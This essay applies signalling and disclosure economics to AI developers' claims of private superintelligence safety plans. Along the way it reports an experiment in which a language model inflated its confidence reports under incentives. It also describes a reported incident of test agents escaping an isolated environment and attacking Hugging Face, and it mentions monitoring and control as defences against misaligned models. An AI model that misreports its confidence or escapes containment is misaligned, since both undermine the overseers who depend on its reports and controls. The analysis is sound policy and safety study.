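# Undisclosed AI safety plans as cheap talk and how outsiders should weigh them

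## What is being claimed when an AI safety plan is said to exist but stays private

A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms people at practically every kind of mental work, including designing better AI. Nobody has built one, but several companies are trying to or expect their current work to lead to one. They are called frontier developers because they train the most capable current models, and the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many researchers, including some at these companies, fear that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would escape human control and possibly cause human extinction. Alignment is the problem of giving an AI system the goals its makers intend.

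A company that sets out to build superintelligence can expect people to ask what its plan is. The more demanding may ask for an end-to-end plan that runs from today's systems to superintelligence and states its assumptions, decision points and conditions for stopping. Sometimes the answer, or the impression listeners take away, is that a safety plan exists but outsiders cannot see what is in it, which is an undisclosed-plan claim. How much this claim should change an outsider's mind depends first on who makes it and exactly what it asserts.

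### Who makes the claim

In the explicit form of this claim, a developer says it has a plan it cannot share. Clear cases are hard to find, at least among the large developers. The closest may be Safe Superintelligence Inc., a start-up that keeps its methods private and whose record is discussed later.

More often a company implies a plan by pointing to internal work. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a mild example in its answer to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Z.ai said it did not yet have an explicit strategy for existential risk from AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI at roughly human level in all areas) but was actively developing one. Z.ai was candid about the missing strategy, but outsiders cannot inspect any of the work it said was under way.

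In the third form, hopeful outsiders attribute a plan to a company that has not claimed to have one. They can easily do this when a published document states a goal but omits the method. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, listed among its safeguards that users should be unable to get harmful help from a model even with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's training to refuse. It did not explain how OpenAI would achieve that. The text is consistent with the charitable reading, that OpenAI knows how and prefers not to say, but also with OpenAI not knowing. When the charitable reading spreads, the company gets credit for a plan it never claimed to have, and it has said nothing false if that reading turns out to be wrong.

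### The challenge of December 2022

The best-known attempt to get AI labs to publish their safety plans was a December 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote it to convey a point from his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, helped edit it. OpenAI had just published its approach to alignment, which was essentially to use relatively unaligned AI to help align AI. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the approach but praised OpenAI for having a plan and making it public. They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to come up with a plan, with branches if necessary, write it up, and announce it "with sensitive parts fuzzed out".

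Bensinger wrote that nobody expects events to follow a plan, but that writing one forces a project to state its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice if two of them conflict or new information has overturned one. This argument had little to do with public relations. He accepted that a company might have reasons to stay abstract about some steps, but he asked for at least something much more concrete than building AGI first and trusting the company to be especially conscientious once it had it.

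He also reported Yudkowsky's impression that neither company was keeping a plan secret, whether better or worse than OpenAI's. Yudkowsky thought they had no plan at all.

This was an impression, and commenters complained that the three had not tested it by sending the companies a draft. Another commenter objected that a norm of showing posts to the organisations they discuss would have a chilling effect, and Bensinger agreed. He added that he would gladly highlight any reply showing that MIRI was flatly wrong, and that people should think less of MIRI if it was.

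One commenter guessed differently, and would be very surprised if either company had done very little big-picture strategic thinking, but less surprised if the company had no consensus view or no clear document setting one out. The commenter added that if a clear document did exist, making it visible would be a useful update, and so would merely saying that it exists. The commenter is treating the bare claim that a plan exists as evidence, which is the assumption that most needs testing.

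Yudkowsky and the commenter may have disagreed less than it seems. If people at an organization think hard about strategy but hold several different views, "they don't have a plan" and "of course they have thought about it" could both be true.

### Five propositions in one sentence

The word "plan" slides about in this way because a listener who hears that a company has one can take in as many as five separate propositions:

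1. A written plan exists.
2. It covers superintelligence, and not only the next few models.
3. The company's leadership has adopted it.
4. It would work.
5. The company would follow it, even when following it became expensive.

Any of these can easily be true without the others. A safety team can write a document that the chief executive has never read. A board can adopt a policy that covers the next two years but not what comes after. A sound plan can also lapse when a competitor pulls ahead. There is already some evidence on this last point. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally as their systems approached specified danger lines. Those pledges were public, so outsiders could compare them with later conduct.

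The plan is reassuring only if all five claims are true. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an 80% chance of being true if the ones before it are true. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A listener who finds each claim plausible should still think that at least one is probably false.

### What Google DeepMind's researcher answered

A discussion on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place, shows how questioning can separate these propositions. Rohin Shah, who works on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, had objected to the common summary that every AI company's safety plan is to have AIs do its alignment homework. He argued that this was wrong about Google DeepMind at least. He compared using AI for alignment research to hiring, where more and better researchers get more of the work done, but nobody would describe his plan as "hire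 people and have them do it". The thread mentions Gemini 3, which Google released in November 2025, so it probably dates from then or later.

As evidence, Shah pointed to a long paper by his team, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). To defend against misalignment, the paper proposes training that aims to produce an aligned model, along with monitoring and access control meant to limit the damage if the model turns out to be misaligned anyway. In an earlier evidence sheet, the Future of Life Institute (2025) highlighted the paper's description of itself as "a roadmap rather than a solution", with many research problems still open.

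A critic then asked whether Shah had a plan for superintelligence. The paper's statement of scope leaves "novel risks from superintelligence" to future work, and the critic doubted that its two lines of defence could hold against a superintelligent system. Shah replied that, as he recalled, the phrase referred to risks other than misalignment, and that the paper's defences could scale to superintelligence, though he expected surprises. He did not think it made sense to have a plan in the sense that people in these debates mean. To the extent that he had one, it was to keep forecasting capabilities and risks some way ahead, work out how to deal with them, and repeat. He stressed that he was speaking for himself and not necessarily for Google DeepMind.

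The two also disagreed about planning in general. The critic expected any large and important project to start from a roadmap, and offered ten-to-one odds that the Apollo programme, the Manhattan Project and similar projects had one early on. In Shah's experience, this holds for projects of up to about ten person-years but fails for large and novel ones. He anticipated the standard objection that you only get one try with superintelligence. He thought the sensible version of this objection was that an approach must at some point transfer from systems that cannot take over to systems that can, and he considered that step much smaller than the one from Gemini 3 to superintelligence.

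The critic finally asked whether another document proposed approaches to superintelligence or analyzed whether the existing ones would be fit for it. A footnote defined a roadmap as a set of core technical problems and plausible solutions to try, all of which might later be discarded. Shah answered that the published paper already contained a roadmap by that definition. He referred the critic to its chapter on misalignment, especially the material on amplified oversight, which uses AI assistance to help people judge work they could not judge unaided.

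He named no other document, but he didn't say that none exists, and an employee may not be free to say everything he knows. Still, a direct question gave him an easy opening to mention internal work on superintelligence, and he pointed to material anyone can download. The standard he accepted is also much lower than an end-to-end plan, since a list of problems and candidate solutions can meet it without including any condition for stopping.

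In a later, undated comment, Shah wrote that he almost never calls the paper a plan, mostly because the AI safety community has given the word a meaning that makes it useless. In his view, someone who announced that Google DeepMind has no plan would be misleading people but would not be misinformed. He had also complained in the original thread that hardly anyone outside the company seemed interested in whether the paper was consistent or likely to work, apart from people who dismissed it without reading it. Developers who get that reception have less reason to publish again.

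### What graders and insiders report

The institute's index is the most systematic outside look at the question. Its July 2026 edition graded nine companies in six areas. In existential safety, Anthropic and OpenAI received D+, Google DeepMind received D, and Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received F. The full report, the two-page summary and the index web page all include the statement that no company exceeds C- in this area, which is true but less precise than the grade table, where the highest grade is D+. According to The Independent, no company scored above D in this area in the previous edition, from December 2025, and five received F.

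The grades are limited evidence about a hidden plan for two reasons. First, three of the area's four indicators concern internal monitoring and control, technical safety research, and support for outside research, rather than strategy. Second, the seven reviewers worked from public material and a survey that only five of the nine companies completed, according to Axios (2026), *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. A company with an excellent private plan would therefore get little or no credit for it. Axios also noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns.

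The evidence sheet containing Z.ai's survey answer, compiled after the summer 2025 edition, records that the institute found no explicit strategy from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind explaining how the company would keep AGI aligned or under control. The institute could only search what was available to it, so this finding doesn't rule out a private strategy.

Employees can know more than outsiders about a company's private plans. In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the race to superintelligence, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, posted in his support. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) paraphrases Hubinger as adding that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. Anthropic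 could still have a more modest plan, such as one for managing the risk until somebody finds a solution. But if it had a finished plan for aligning superintelligence, Hubinger is one of the people who should have read it.

Nearly four years after the 2022 challenge, a senior safety researcher at one of the two companies has said something close to what Yudkowsky guessed, and a researcher at the other has called a similar statement misleading but not wrong. These remarks don't settle what was true in 2022, but they make it harder for optimists to argue that either company has a secret plan today.

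### Sender, receiver, type and likelihood ratio

Signaling theory, a branch of economics, studies what people can learn from the statements and actions of others who know more than they do. In its terms, the sender is the party that has the information and speaks, here the developer. The receiver is the party that must judge what it hears, such as a legislator, an investor, or a member of the public. The sender's type is the hidden fact the receiver wants to learn, here whether the developer has a plan and how good it is.

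The receiver starts with some opinion about the type and revises it as evidence comes in. The likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence should count. It is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Bayes' rule then gives the revised opinion, in the form of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

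An outsider could weigh a statement like Hubinger's as follows, again with illustrative numbers. The outsider starts with a 25% probability that a developer has an end-to-end plan, or odds of 1:3. The developer's head of alignment then announces that there is none. If a plan did exist, he might still say this 5% of the time, because nobody had told him or because he uses the word "plan" strictly. If no plan existed, he might say it 50% of the time, since many people in his position would keep quiet. The likelihood ratio is 5/50, or 0.1, so the odds fall from 1:3 to 1:30, and the probability falls from 25% to about 3%.

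Evidence with a likelihood ratio above 1 raises the odds of a claim, and evidence with a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged, however impressive it sounds. Each ratio applies to only one claim. A developer's announcement that it has a private plan might be three times as likely if a written document exists as if none does, but almost equally likely whether or not the plan would work. An outsider who uses the first ratio to judge whether the plan would work becomes more confident about the safety of superintelligence than the announcement justifies.

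## How much a bare claim can convey when saying it costs nothing

How strongly a developer's claim to have an undisclosed plan counts as evidence depends mostly on how often a developer without a plan would make the same claim. Economists call a message cheap talk when it is as easy to send if false as if true, and the listener cannot check it. "We have a plan that we can't share" closely fits this definition. Cheap talk can still inform people, but only under conditions that developers often fail to meet when they talk about their own safety.

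### Two developers who both want trust

Suppose some developers have a safety plan for superintelligence and others don't. All of them want outsiders to think they have one, because a trusted developer finds it easier to raise money, hire researchers and avoid regulation. For illustration, suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a given developer has a plan.

Suppose that at first only developers with a safety plan claim to have one. Hearing the claim then raises an outsider's probability that the developer has a plan from 20% to 100%. But a developer without a plan can gain the same trust just by saying the same thing, so it makes the claim too. Now that both types make the claim, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the outsider's probability should stay at 20%.

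More impressive wording doesn't help if outsiders can't check it. If developers with a plan start calling theirs comprehensive, developers without one can use the same adjective in their next press release. The two types of developer then pool, meaning they behave alike and nobody can tell them apart. This also hurts the developer with a real plan, which gets no credit for telling the truth and so has a reason to look for signals that are harder to produce than a sentence.

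*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) argues that AI companies' explicit statements of ethical commitment cannot signal ethical intent on their own. To do so, the statements would have to correlate reliably with ethical behavior by the companies that make them.

Listeners who expect honesty can make the problem worse. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) analyze a game in which an AI agent reports how confident it is about a task and a user decides whether to pay the agent to do it. They prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behavior that no one can gain by changing only their own part. If the user assumes the agent is honest, she reads a failure as an honest mistake, so an agent that expects to fail can safely claim confidence. Similarly, if an AI system went wrong, people who had assumed that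 an unseen safety plan existed might conclude that a sincere plan had met a hard problem.

### What gets through when interests partly overlap

The two-type story is extreme because the developer wants the same degree of trust whatever the truth is. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel built the standard model of a milder conflict of interest in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, the sender wants a response that rises with the truth but is always higher than the truth warrants by a fixed amount, called the bias.

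To apply it here, let θ be the quality of a developer's plan, from 0 (useless) to 1 (sound), with every value equally likely. The developer sees θ and sends a message. The outsider then chooses a level of trust, a. The two sides have these losses:

- outsider's loss = (a − θ)²
- developer's loss = (a − θ − b)²

The outsider therefore wants trust to match quality, and the developer wants it to exceed quality by the bias b.

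Outsiders cannot rely on an exact report from a developer with even a small bias toward exaggeration. If they believed every number they heard, a developer with a plan of quality 0.50 and a bias of 0.05 would report 0.55. Coarse messages can still be credible because each covers a range of qualities. To exaggerate, the developer would have to claim the next range up, which may bring more trust than it wants.

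The cut points between ranges follow from this. An outsider who hears a message chooses the midpoint of its range. A developer exactly at a cut point must be indifferent between the two neighboring messages, so its ideal level of trust, the cut point plus b, must lie halfway between their midpoints. Working this through shows that each range must be longer than the one below it by 4b. If there are N messages and the lowest range has length L, the lengths add up to 1 when:

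NL + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

L must be positive, so the maximum number of messages is the largest whole number N for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

When b = 1/20, three messages give 2 × 3 × 2 × 1/20 = 0.6, which is below 1, but four give 1.2, which exceeds it. The most informative equilibrium therefore has three messages, and the first range has length L = (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.133. The three ranges are 0 to 0.133, 0.133 to 0.467, and 0.467 to 1.

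Three messages are still quite informative. With no message at all, the outsider's best guess is 0.5 and the average squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083. Three messages cut the error to about 0.016, a reduction of 81%. At b = 1/5, only two messages remain, with a cut point at 0.1, and the reduction shrinks to 27%. Two messages require 4b to be less than 1, so once b reaches 1/4, only one message remains and it conveys nothing.

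The ranges also widen toward the top. When b = 1/20, the most flattering message covers more than half of all possible plans, while the least flattering covers about an eighth. An admission of weakness is therefore more precise than a boast, which is a reason to give weight to remarks like Hubinger's about Anthropic.

### What bias means for a developer

A bias of 1/4 means that a developer whose plan merits trust of 0.5 wants outsiders to give it 0.75. A company could easily want that much, because its next funding round, its freedom from new rules and its ability to recruit may all depend on whether people think it can handle what it is building.

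Executives can be biased even when they act in good faith. They may believe that their company is more careful than its rivals and that the world is safer if they reach superintelligence first. They would then want outsiders to be more reassured than the plan justifies, because a worried legislature might slow them down and let a less careful rival overtake them.

Developers and outsiders both want safety plans to work, since nobody at a developer benefits from losing control of a superintelligence. This shared interest gives a developer a reason to have a good plan, but much less reason to be candid about a bad one, because it might then be unable to continue.

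The model also assumes that the outsider knows b. In reality an outsider has to guess it, so two people who disagree about a company's motives will reasonably learn different amounts from the same statement.

### From 20% to 25%

Not every developer without a plan will claim to have one. Some executives dislike lying, some lawyers strike out sentences they can't support, and employees who know the truth may talk. Suppose, again for illustration, that a developer with a plan covering superintelligence would claim to have one with probability 0.8, and a developer without such a plan would do so with probability 0.6.

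In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, 20 have a safety plan, and 16 of them claim to have one. The other 80 have no plan, but 48 of them claim one anyway. Of the 64 claims, 16 are true, so an outsider who hears a developer claim a plan should raise the probability that it has one from 20% to 16/64, or 25%. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.6, about 1.33, which moves the odds from 1:4 to 1:3.

The result depends heavily on the 0.6, the rate at which developers without a plan claim to have one. If they made the claim as often as developers with a plan, the probability that a developer making it has a plan would stay at 20%. For that probability to reach 50%, developers without a plan would have to make the claim only a fifth of the time. If a developer makes no claim, the probability that it has a plan drops to 4/36, or about 11%, which gives developers without a plan another reason to claim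 one.

The 25% also covers only the first two of the five propositions set out earlier, so the chance that all five are true must be lower.

### When free words are worth believing

A claim that takes no effort or sacrifice to make can still be informative when speaker and listener want the same thing. For example, a pilot who tells a control tower that the plane is low on fuel gains nothing by misleading it. Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin, in *Cheap Talk* (1996), distinguish two properties that make a message more believable. A message is self-signaling if the speaker wants people to believe it when it is true but not when it is false. A statement of intent is self-committing if following through is the speaker's best course once people believe the statement and act on it.

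A developer's claim to have an undisclosed safety plan is not self-signaling, because a developer without a plan would want people to believe it just as much. The claim is also only weakly self-committing, because if outsiders believe it and relax, the developer has less reason to write the plan.

A promise to slow down if rivals slow down conveys more. Suppose a developer prefers a joint slowdown to a race, and a race to slowing down alone. Its promise is self-committing, because if its rivals believe it and slow down, the developer does best by keeping it. But the promise is not self-signaling, because a developer that intends to race also wants its rivals to believe it and slow down, so that it can take the lead. Rivals therefore still have to work out which kind of developer they are facing.

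### One sentence for several audiences

A developer rarely speaks to only one group. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), Farrell and Robert Gibbons studied a speaker with two listeners who would react differently to the same news. They found that a second listener can make the speaker more or less credible.

A developer might claim that its private plan would make it stop training under certain conditions. Regulators like such plans, but investors don't. The illustrative numbers below show what each type of developer gains or loses if listeners believe the claim.

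| Developer | With regulators | With investors | Net effect in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would really stop | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Would not stop | +3 | −4 | −1 |

The developer that would not stop loses more with investors here by promising to stop, because it needs a large new funding round to keep racing. In private, both types promise regulators they will stop and tell investors they won't, so neither audience learns anything. In public, both audiences hear the same claim, and only the developer that would really stop gains by making it, so the claim becomes believable.

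A second audience can also make a speaker less honest. A developer that wants help might tell a regulator in confidence that its controls are weak, but deny it if investors were listening. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, gives some protection to confidential disclosures. It requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and it exempts those summaries from public-records requests.

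A bare claim to have a safety plan is weak evidence that one exists, because investors, regulators and prospective employees all like to hear it and none of them punishes an exaggeration. Rivals may even make a true claim riskier than a false one, since they have a reason to poach the people who wrote a real secret plan. Current staff are the most useful check, because they can compare a public claim with what they see at work and contradict it or resign.

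How well a public statement constrains the speaker also depends on every audience interpreting it the same way. Rosenstock points out that one signal can mean different things to different receivers. A vague public statement can therefore work like several private ones. Worried listeners hear that the company might stop, while investors hear that it has the risks under control and will continue.

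In 2026, campaigners for a ban on superintelligence accused Anthropic and OpenAI of deliberately taking positions that pleased somebody but did not bind the company. Anthropic had written that self-improving AI could increase the risk of losing control, and that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing. News outlets reported this as a call for a pause, but the campaigners pointed out that Anthropic had not called for one and was still pursuing self-improving AI. They made a similar case against OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended regulation to Congress in 2023, but by 2025 the company was warning that regulation would weaken America against China. In 2026 it endorsed state legislation in Illinois after a year of trying to override state rules.

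Others answered that a company can honestly believe in both the benefits and the dangers of its work, and can consistently want the option of a pause without wanting one now. They attributed the lack of firm commitments to uncertainty and competition. They also pointed out that the campaigners had quoted selectively. The campaigners had accused an Anthropic co-founder of sidestepping a television question about loss of control, but he had ended his answer on that subject.

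OpenAI's leaders have their own reason to treat rapid release and safety as compatible. Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argue that the future is safer if power is widely distributed, so that more people can help society withstand the disruption AI causes (quoted in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, *Los Angeles Times*, 2026).

The defense is a reasonable argument that the companies are sincere, but it gives less reason to treat their statements as evidence. If a sincere company and a calculating one would both have written the same paragraph, an outsider can't tell from the paragraph which one wrote it.

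### Making a lie cost something

A claim is no longer pure cheap talk if lying carries a penalty, such as a bad conscience, the risk of a leak, a fine, or a damaged reputation in later dealings. Navin Kartik added such a penalty to the Crawford and Sobel model in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009). In the equilibria he studied, senders exaggerate and receivers discount what they hear. Senders with low values can still reveal themselves, because a receiver who knows how much they exaggerate can work out the truth. Senders with high values run out of room to exaggerate and bunch together at the top of the scale, though fewer do so when the penalty for lying is larger.

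"We have a plan for superintelligence" is near the top of the scale of reassuring claims, where developers with plans of different quality tend to say the same thing. How much the claim conveys depends on the consequences of making it falsely, and California has tried to impose a penalty for doing so.

SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its frontier models, or about its management of that risk. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not mislead people about how they carry out or comply with their published safety frameworks. Neither rule applies to a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", but a sincere statement that was unreasonable can still violate them.

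The penalty is small for companies of this size. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps it at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The amount depends on how severe the violation is, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill lowered the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. The penalty clause names only large developers, although the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers smaller ones too. Safe Superintelligence would therefore not face this fine unless its revenue passed the threshold.

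A vague claim of a private plan might fall within the rule's subject matter, because the statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer could object that it was talking about a future superintelligence and not about any model it has. That objection would be weaker if the developer had offered the plan as a reason to let it keep developing its current models.

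It is harder to prove that the claim is false. "We have a safety plan" is literally true if somebody has written a document with that title, however thin. A prosecutor could still call the statement misleading, but would have to show what listeners took it to mean and that this differed materially from the truth. The company could answer that it reasonably regarded its research agenda as a plan. It would be at much greater legal risk if it had said that its board had adopted a written plan that covers superintelligence and lists the conditions for stopping, because a court could check each part of that claim against internal documents.

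The law makes specific claims more informative than vague ones because they are riskier to fake. It also gives developers a reason to stay vague or say nothing about catastrophic risk, as some critics have complained. Large developers must still publish a framework, but it need not contain an end-to-end plan.

Employees would most likely be the ones to expose a false claim. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law protects staff who report materially false statements about a large developer's framework. A private plan may fall outside that framework. The employee would then need another protected ground, such as a violation of the broader rule on catastrophic-risk statements.

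Early accusations under SB 53 have concerned more concrete matters than a private plan. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this. The group later argued that SpaceXAI may have broken the law by releasing Grok 4.5 without the required transparency reports, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. A watchdog group can make such accusations but cannot sue for the penalty.

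California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026. That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that agents had already escaped, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies. If it did fail to follow them, outsiders who gave the company credit for policies they couldn't see were too generous.

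The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. IBTimes UK reported in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves, plus any profits from the alleged misconduct, and that no court has yet ruled on the allegations. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

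Even if the state won completely, outsiders would learn little about how to weigh claims of undisclosed plans. The disputed assurances were about what OpenAI was doing at the time, and prosecutors could compare them with the escape. A claim about a plan for superintelligence may not be testable in a comparable way until superintelligence is close, when a fine would be of limited use.

### People are more honest than the models, up to a point

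Laboratory experiments suggest that people's messages convey more information than the theory predicts. Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-Yi Wang tested a version of the Crawford and Sobel model in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2006). A sender saw a number drawn from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and sent a receiver a message about it. The receiver then chose a whole number from 1 to 9 and earned most by matching the true number. The sender earned most if the receiver overshot the true number by a set amount, which was 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4 in different versions of the game.

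Messages became less informative as the bias grew, as the theory predicts. But they remained more informative than predicted, and receivers relied on them more than predicted. With a bias of 4, a purely self-interested sender can convey nothing, so the receiver should always choose 5. Yet the senders' messages still revealed something about the true number, and receivers responded to them.

Uri Gneezy measured lying more directly in *Deception* (2005). A sender knew how two options would divide money between them and a receiver, and told the receiver, who didn't know the amounts, which option would earn the receiver more. When a lie could gain the sender $1 and lose the receiver $1, 36% of senders lied. When it could gain the sender $1 and lose the receiver $10, 17% lied. When it could gain the sender $10 and lose the receiver $10, 52% lied. About 78% of receivers followed the advice.

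These rates can replace the guess of 0.6 in the earlier example, though the results would not be measurements of AI companies. If 17% of developers without a plan claimed to have one, the claim would raise the probability of a plan from 20% to 54%. If 36% of them did, the probability would rise to 36%, and if 52% did, it would rise to 28%. A developer's position somewhat resembles the version of the experiment where both sums were $10, because the developer has a lot to gain and others have a lot to lose. But the people in the experiment were deciding alone over small sums, while a company can choose its spokesperson, rehearse the wording and divide the responsibility among many people.

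Arghal and colleagues put a language model in the sender's role and told the model its true chance of success on each task, so any exaggeration had to come from the incentives rather than poor self-knowledge. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, although it exaggerated less than the theory predicts when the best strategy was to exaggerate every time. The researchers calculated that this reporting would destroy 68% of what the user could have gained by delegating. Of that loss, 71% was unrecoverable even for a user who knew exactly how the model exaggerated, because the reports no longer contained the necessary information.

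## What an outsider can infer from the decision not to publish

When a developer says it has a private safety plan, outsiders can learn from its decision not to publish the plan as well as from the claim itself. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, a seller who keeps quiet about quality must have the worst quality there is. Economists call the reasoning behind this classic result unraveling. AI developers meet the conditions only in part, so their silence is weaker evidence. How much weaker depends mainly on the downsides of publishing and on whether outsiders can be sure there is anything to publish.

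### Five developers with something to show

Suppose five developers each have a safety plan, and the plans deserve ratings of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Outsiders know these five ratings but not which developer has which plan. Every developer wants the highest rating it can get, and publishing a plan shows outsiders the rating it deserves.

If nobody publishes, outsiders give each developer the average, 0.5. The developers at 0.9 and 0.7 can do better, so they publish. The other three average 0.3, so the developer at 0.5 publishes too. That leaves 0.3 and 0.1, with an average of 0.2, so the developer at 0.3 publishes. Only the worst developer is still silent, so outsiders know it is at 0.1.

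The argument assumes that publishing has no downside for the developer. It also assumes that outsiders can check the quality of what they read, know that a silent developer has a plan it could publish, and follow the reasoning to the end.

AI safety plans are especially hard to check. Experts disagree about whether using AI to align AI can work, so a developer with a good plan can't be sure that publishing it would help. If readers rate undisclosed plans at 0.5 on average, a developer whose plan is worth 0.7 does better by staying silent when readers would rate the published plan at 0.4. Shah's complaint that people dismissed his team's paper without reading it suggests that this worry is realistic.

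### When publishing has a price

Robert Verrecchia relaxed the first assumption in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). To apply his idea here, let the quality of plans run from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and let publication cost every developer the same amount c, measured in the same units as the rating. Suppose developers publish only plans better than some cut-off t. The silent plans then lie between 0 and t, so outsiders rate a silent developer at t/2. A developer exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between publishing, which is worth t − c, and staying silent:

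t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

When the publication cost c is 0.2, developers publish only plans worth more than 0.4, and the average unpublished plan is worth 0.2. A developer with a plan worth 0.39 would be left with 0.19 after publishing, so it stays silent and accepts a rating of 0.2. Silence lowers the rating from 0.5 to 0.2, but some silent developers have plans almost twice as good as outsiders assume. If c reaches 0.5, nobody publishes and outsiders learn nothing from silence.

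Defenders of secrecy sometimes have a different case in mind, in which the best plans are the most dangerous to publish. Suppose that plans above 0.9 contain secrets so valuable that no developer would release them, while all other plans are free to publish. Bad plans can now hide behind excellent ones. Silent developers have plans either below t or above 0.9, and t is again the point where publishing and silence are equally good:

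t = (t²/2 + 0.095) / (t + 0.1)

The right-hand side is the average quality of the silent plans, and the solution is about 0.35. At that solution, roughly 22% of silent developers have an excellent plan and the rest have a poor one. So an outsider who accepts that some plans are too good to publish should still expect most unpublished plans to be poor, at least with these numbers.

### When there may be no plan

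Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, dropped the assumption that outsiders know there is something to disclose, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed the idea in 1988. Suppose a share p of developers have a plan, which they can publish for free. The others have nothing to publish, and outsiders rate them at 0.5 because whatever they eventually write could turn out well or badly. Silent developers are now a mixture of those without a plan and those with a plan below t, so their average rating is:

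[(1 − p) × ½ + p × t × t/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t]

Because publishing is free, a developer at the cut-off is indifferent when this average equals t. Rearranging gives:

pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0

If half of developers have a plan, t is about 0.41, and if nine in ten do, it falls to about 0.24. A bad plan is easier to hide when many developers have no plan, because a silent developer may then simply not have one.

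The rating of 0.5 for having no plan is generous, though. Dye was writing about managers who might not have received some news, and an average company can easily be without news. A company close to building superintelligence without a plan is more worrying. If outsiders rate such a company at 0, any plan is better than silence, so every developer with a plan publishes it and outsiders can again infer the worst from silence.

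The cost of publishing is then the only reason to give a silent developer the benefit of the doubt. If half of developers have a plan, publishing costs 0.2 and having no plan is rated 0, developers publish only plans rated above about 0.22. Only 18% of silent developers then have a plan, compared with 50% of all developers.

### Adding a claim to the silence

If every developer that hasn't published a plan can claim to have a private one, the claim doesn't help any of them. In the last example, 18% of the developers making the claim would have a plan, the same share as when they said nothing.

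Claiming to have an unpublished plan can even lower a developer's rating if outsiders believe the claim. In the earlier case, publishing is free, half of developers have a plan, and outsiders rate having no plan at 0.5. They rate a silent developer at 0.41, largely because it may not have a plan. If the developer convinces them that it has one, they will conclude that the plan is below 0.41, because it would have published a better one, and will rate it at about 0.21.

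A developer that claims to have an undisclosed safety plan also needs to explain why it cannot publish the plan. But that explanation is also cheap talk if a developer with no plan could give the same one.

### Reasons for keeping a plan private

Dye's paper distinguishes proprietary information, whose release could change a company's future earnings, from nonproprietary information, whose release would change its share price but not its earnings. A training method that rivals could copy is proprietary. A plan's lack of any condition for stopping is closer to nonproprietary, because disclosing it would mainly make the company's reputation more accurate. Outsiders have better reason to accept secrecy about the training method than about the missing stopping condition.

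Publishing a safety plan risks leaking capability insights. A technique for getting reliable alignment research out of an AI system, for example, might also help a rival automate the rest of its research. But a developer without a safety plan could give the same reason for not publishing, because it also has valuable methods to protect. The reason also justifies withholding only part of a plan. A rival would learn little about training from a list of the test results that would make the company stop, or from the name of the person with authority to stop it.

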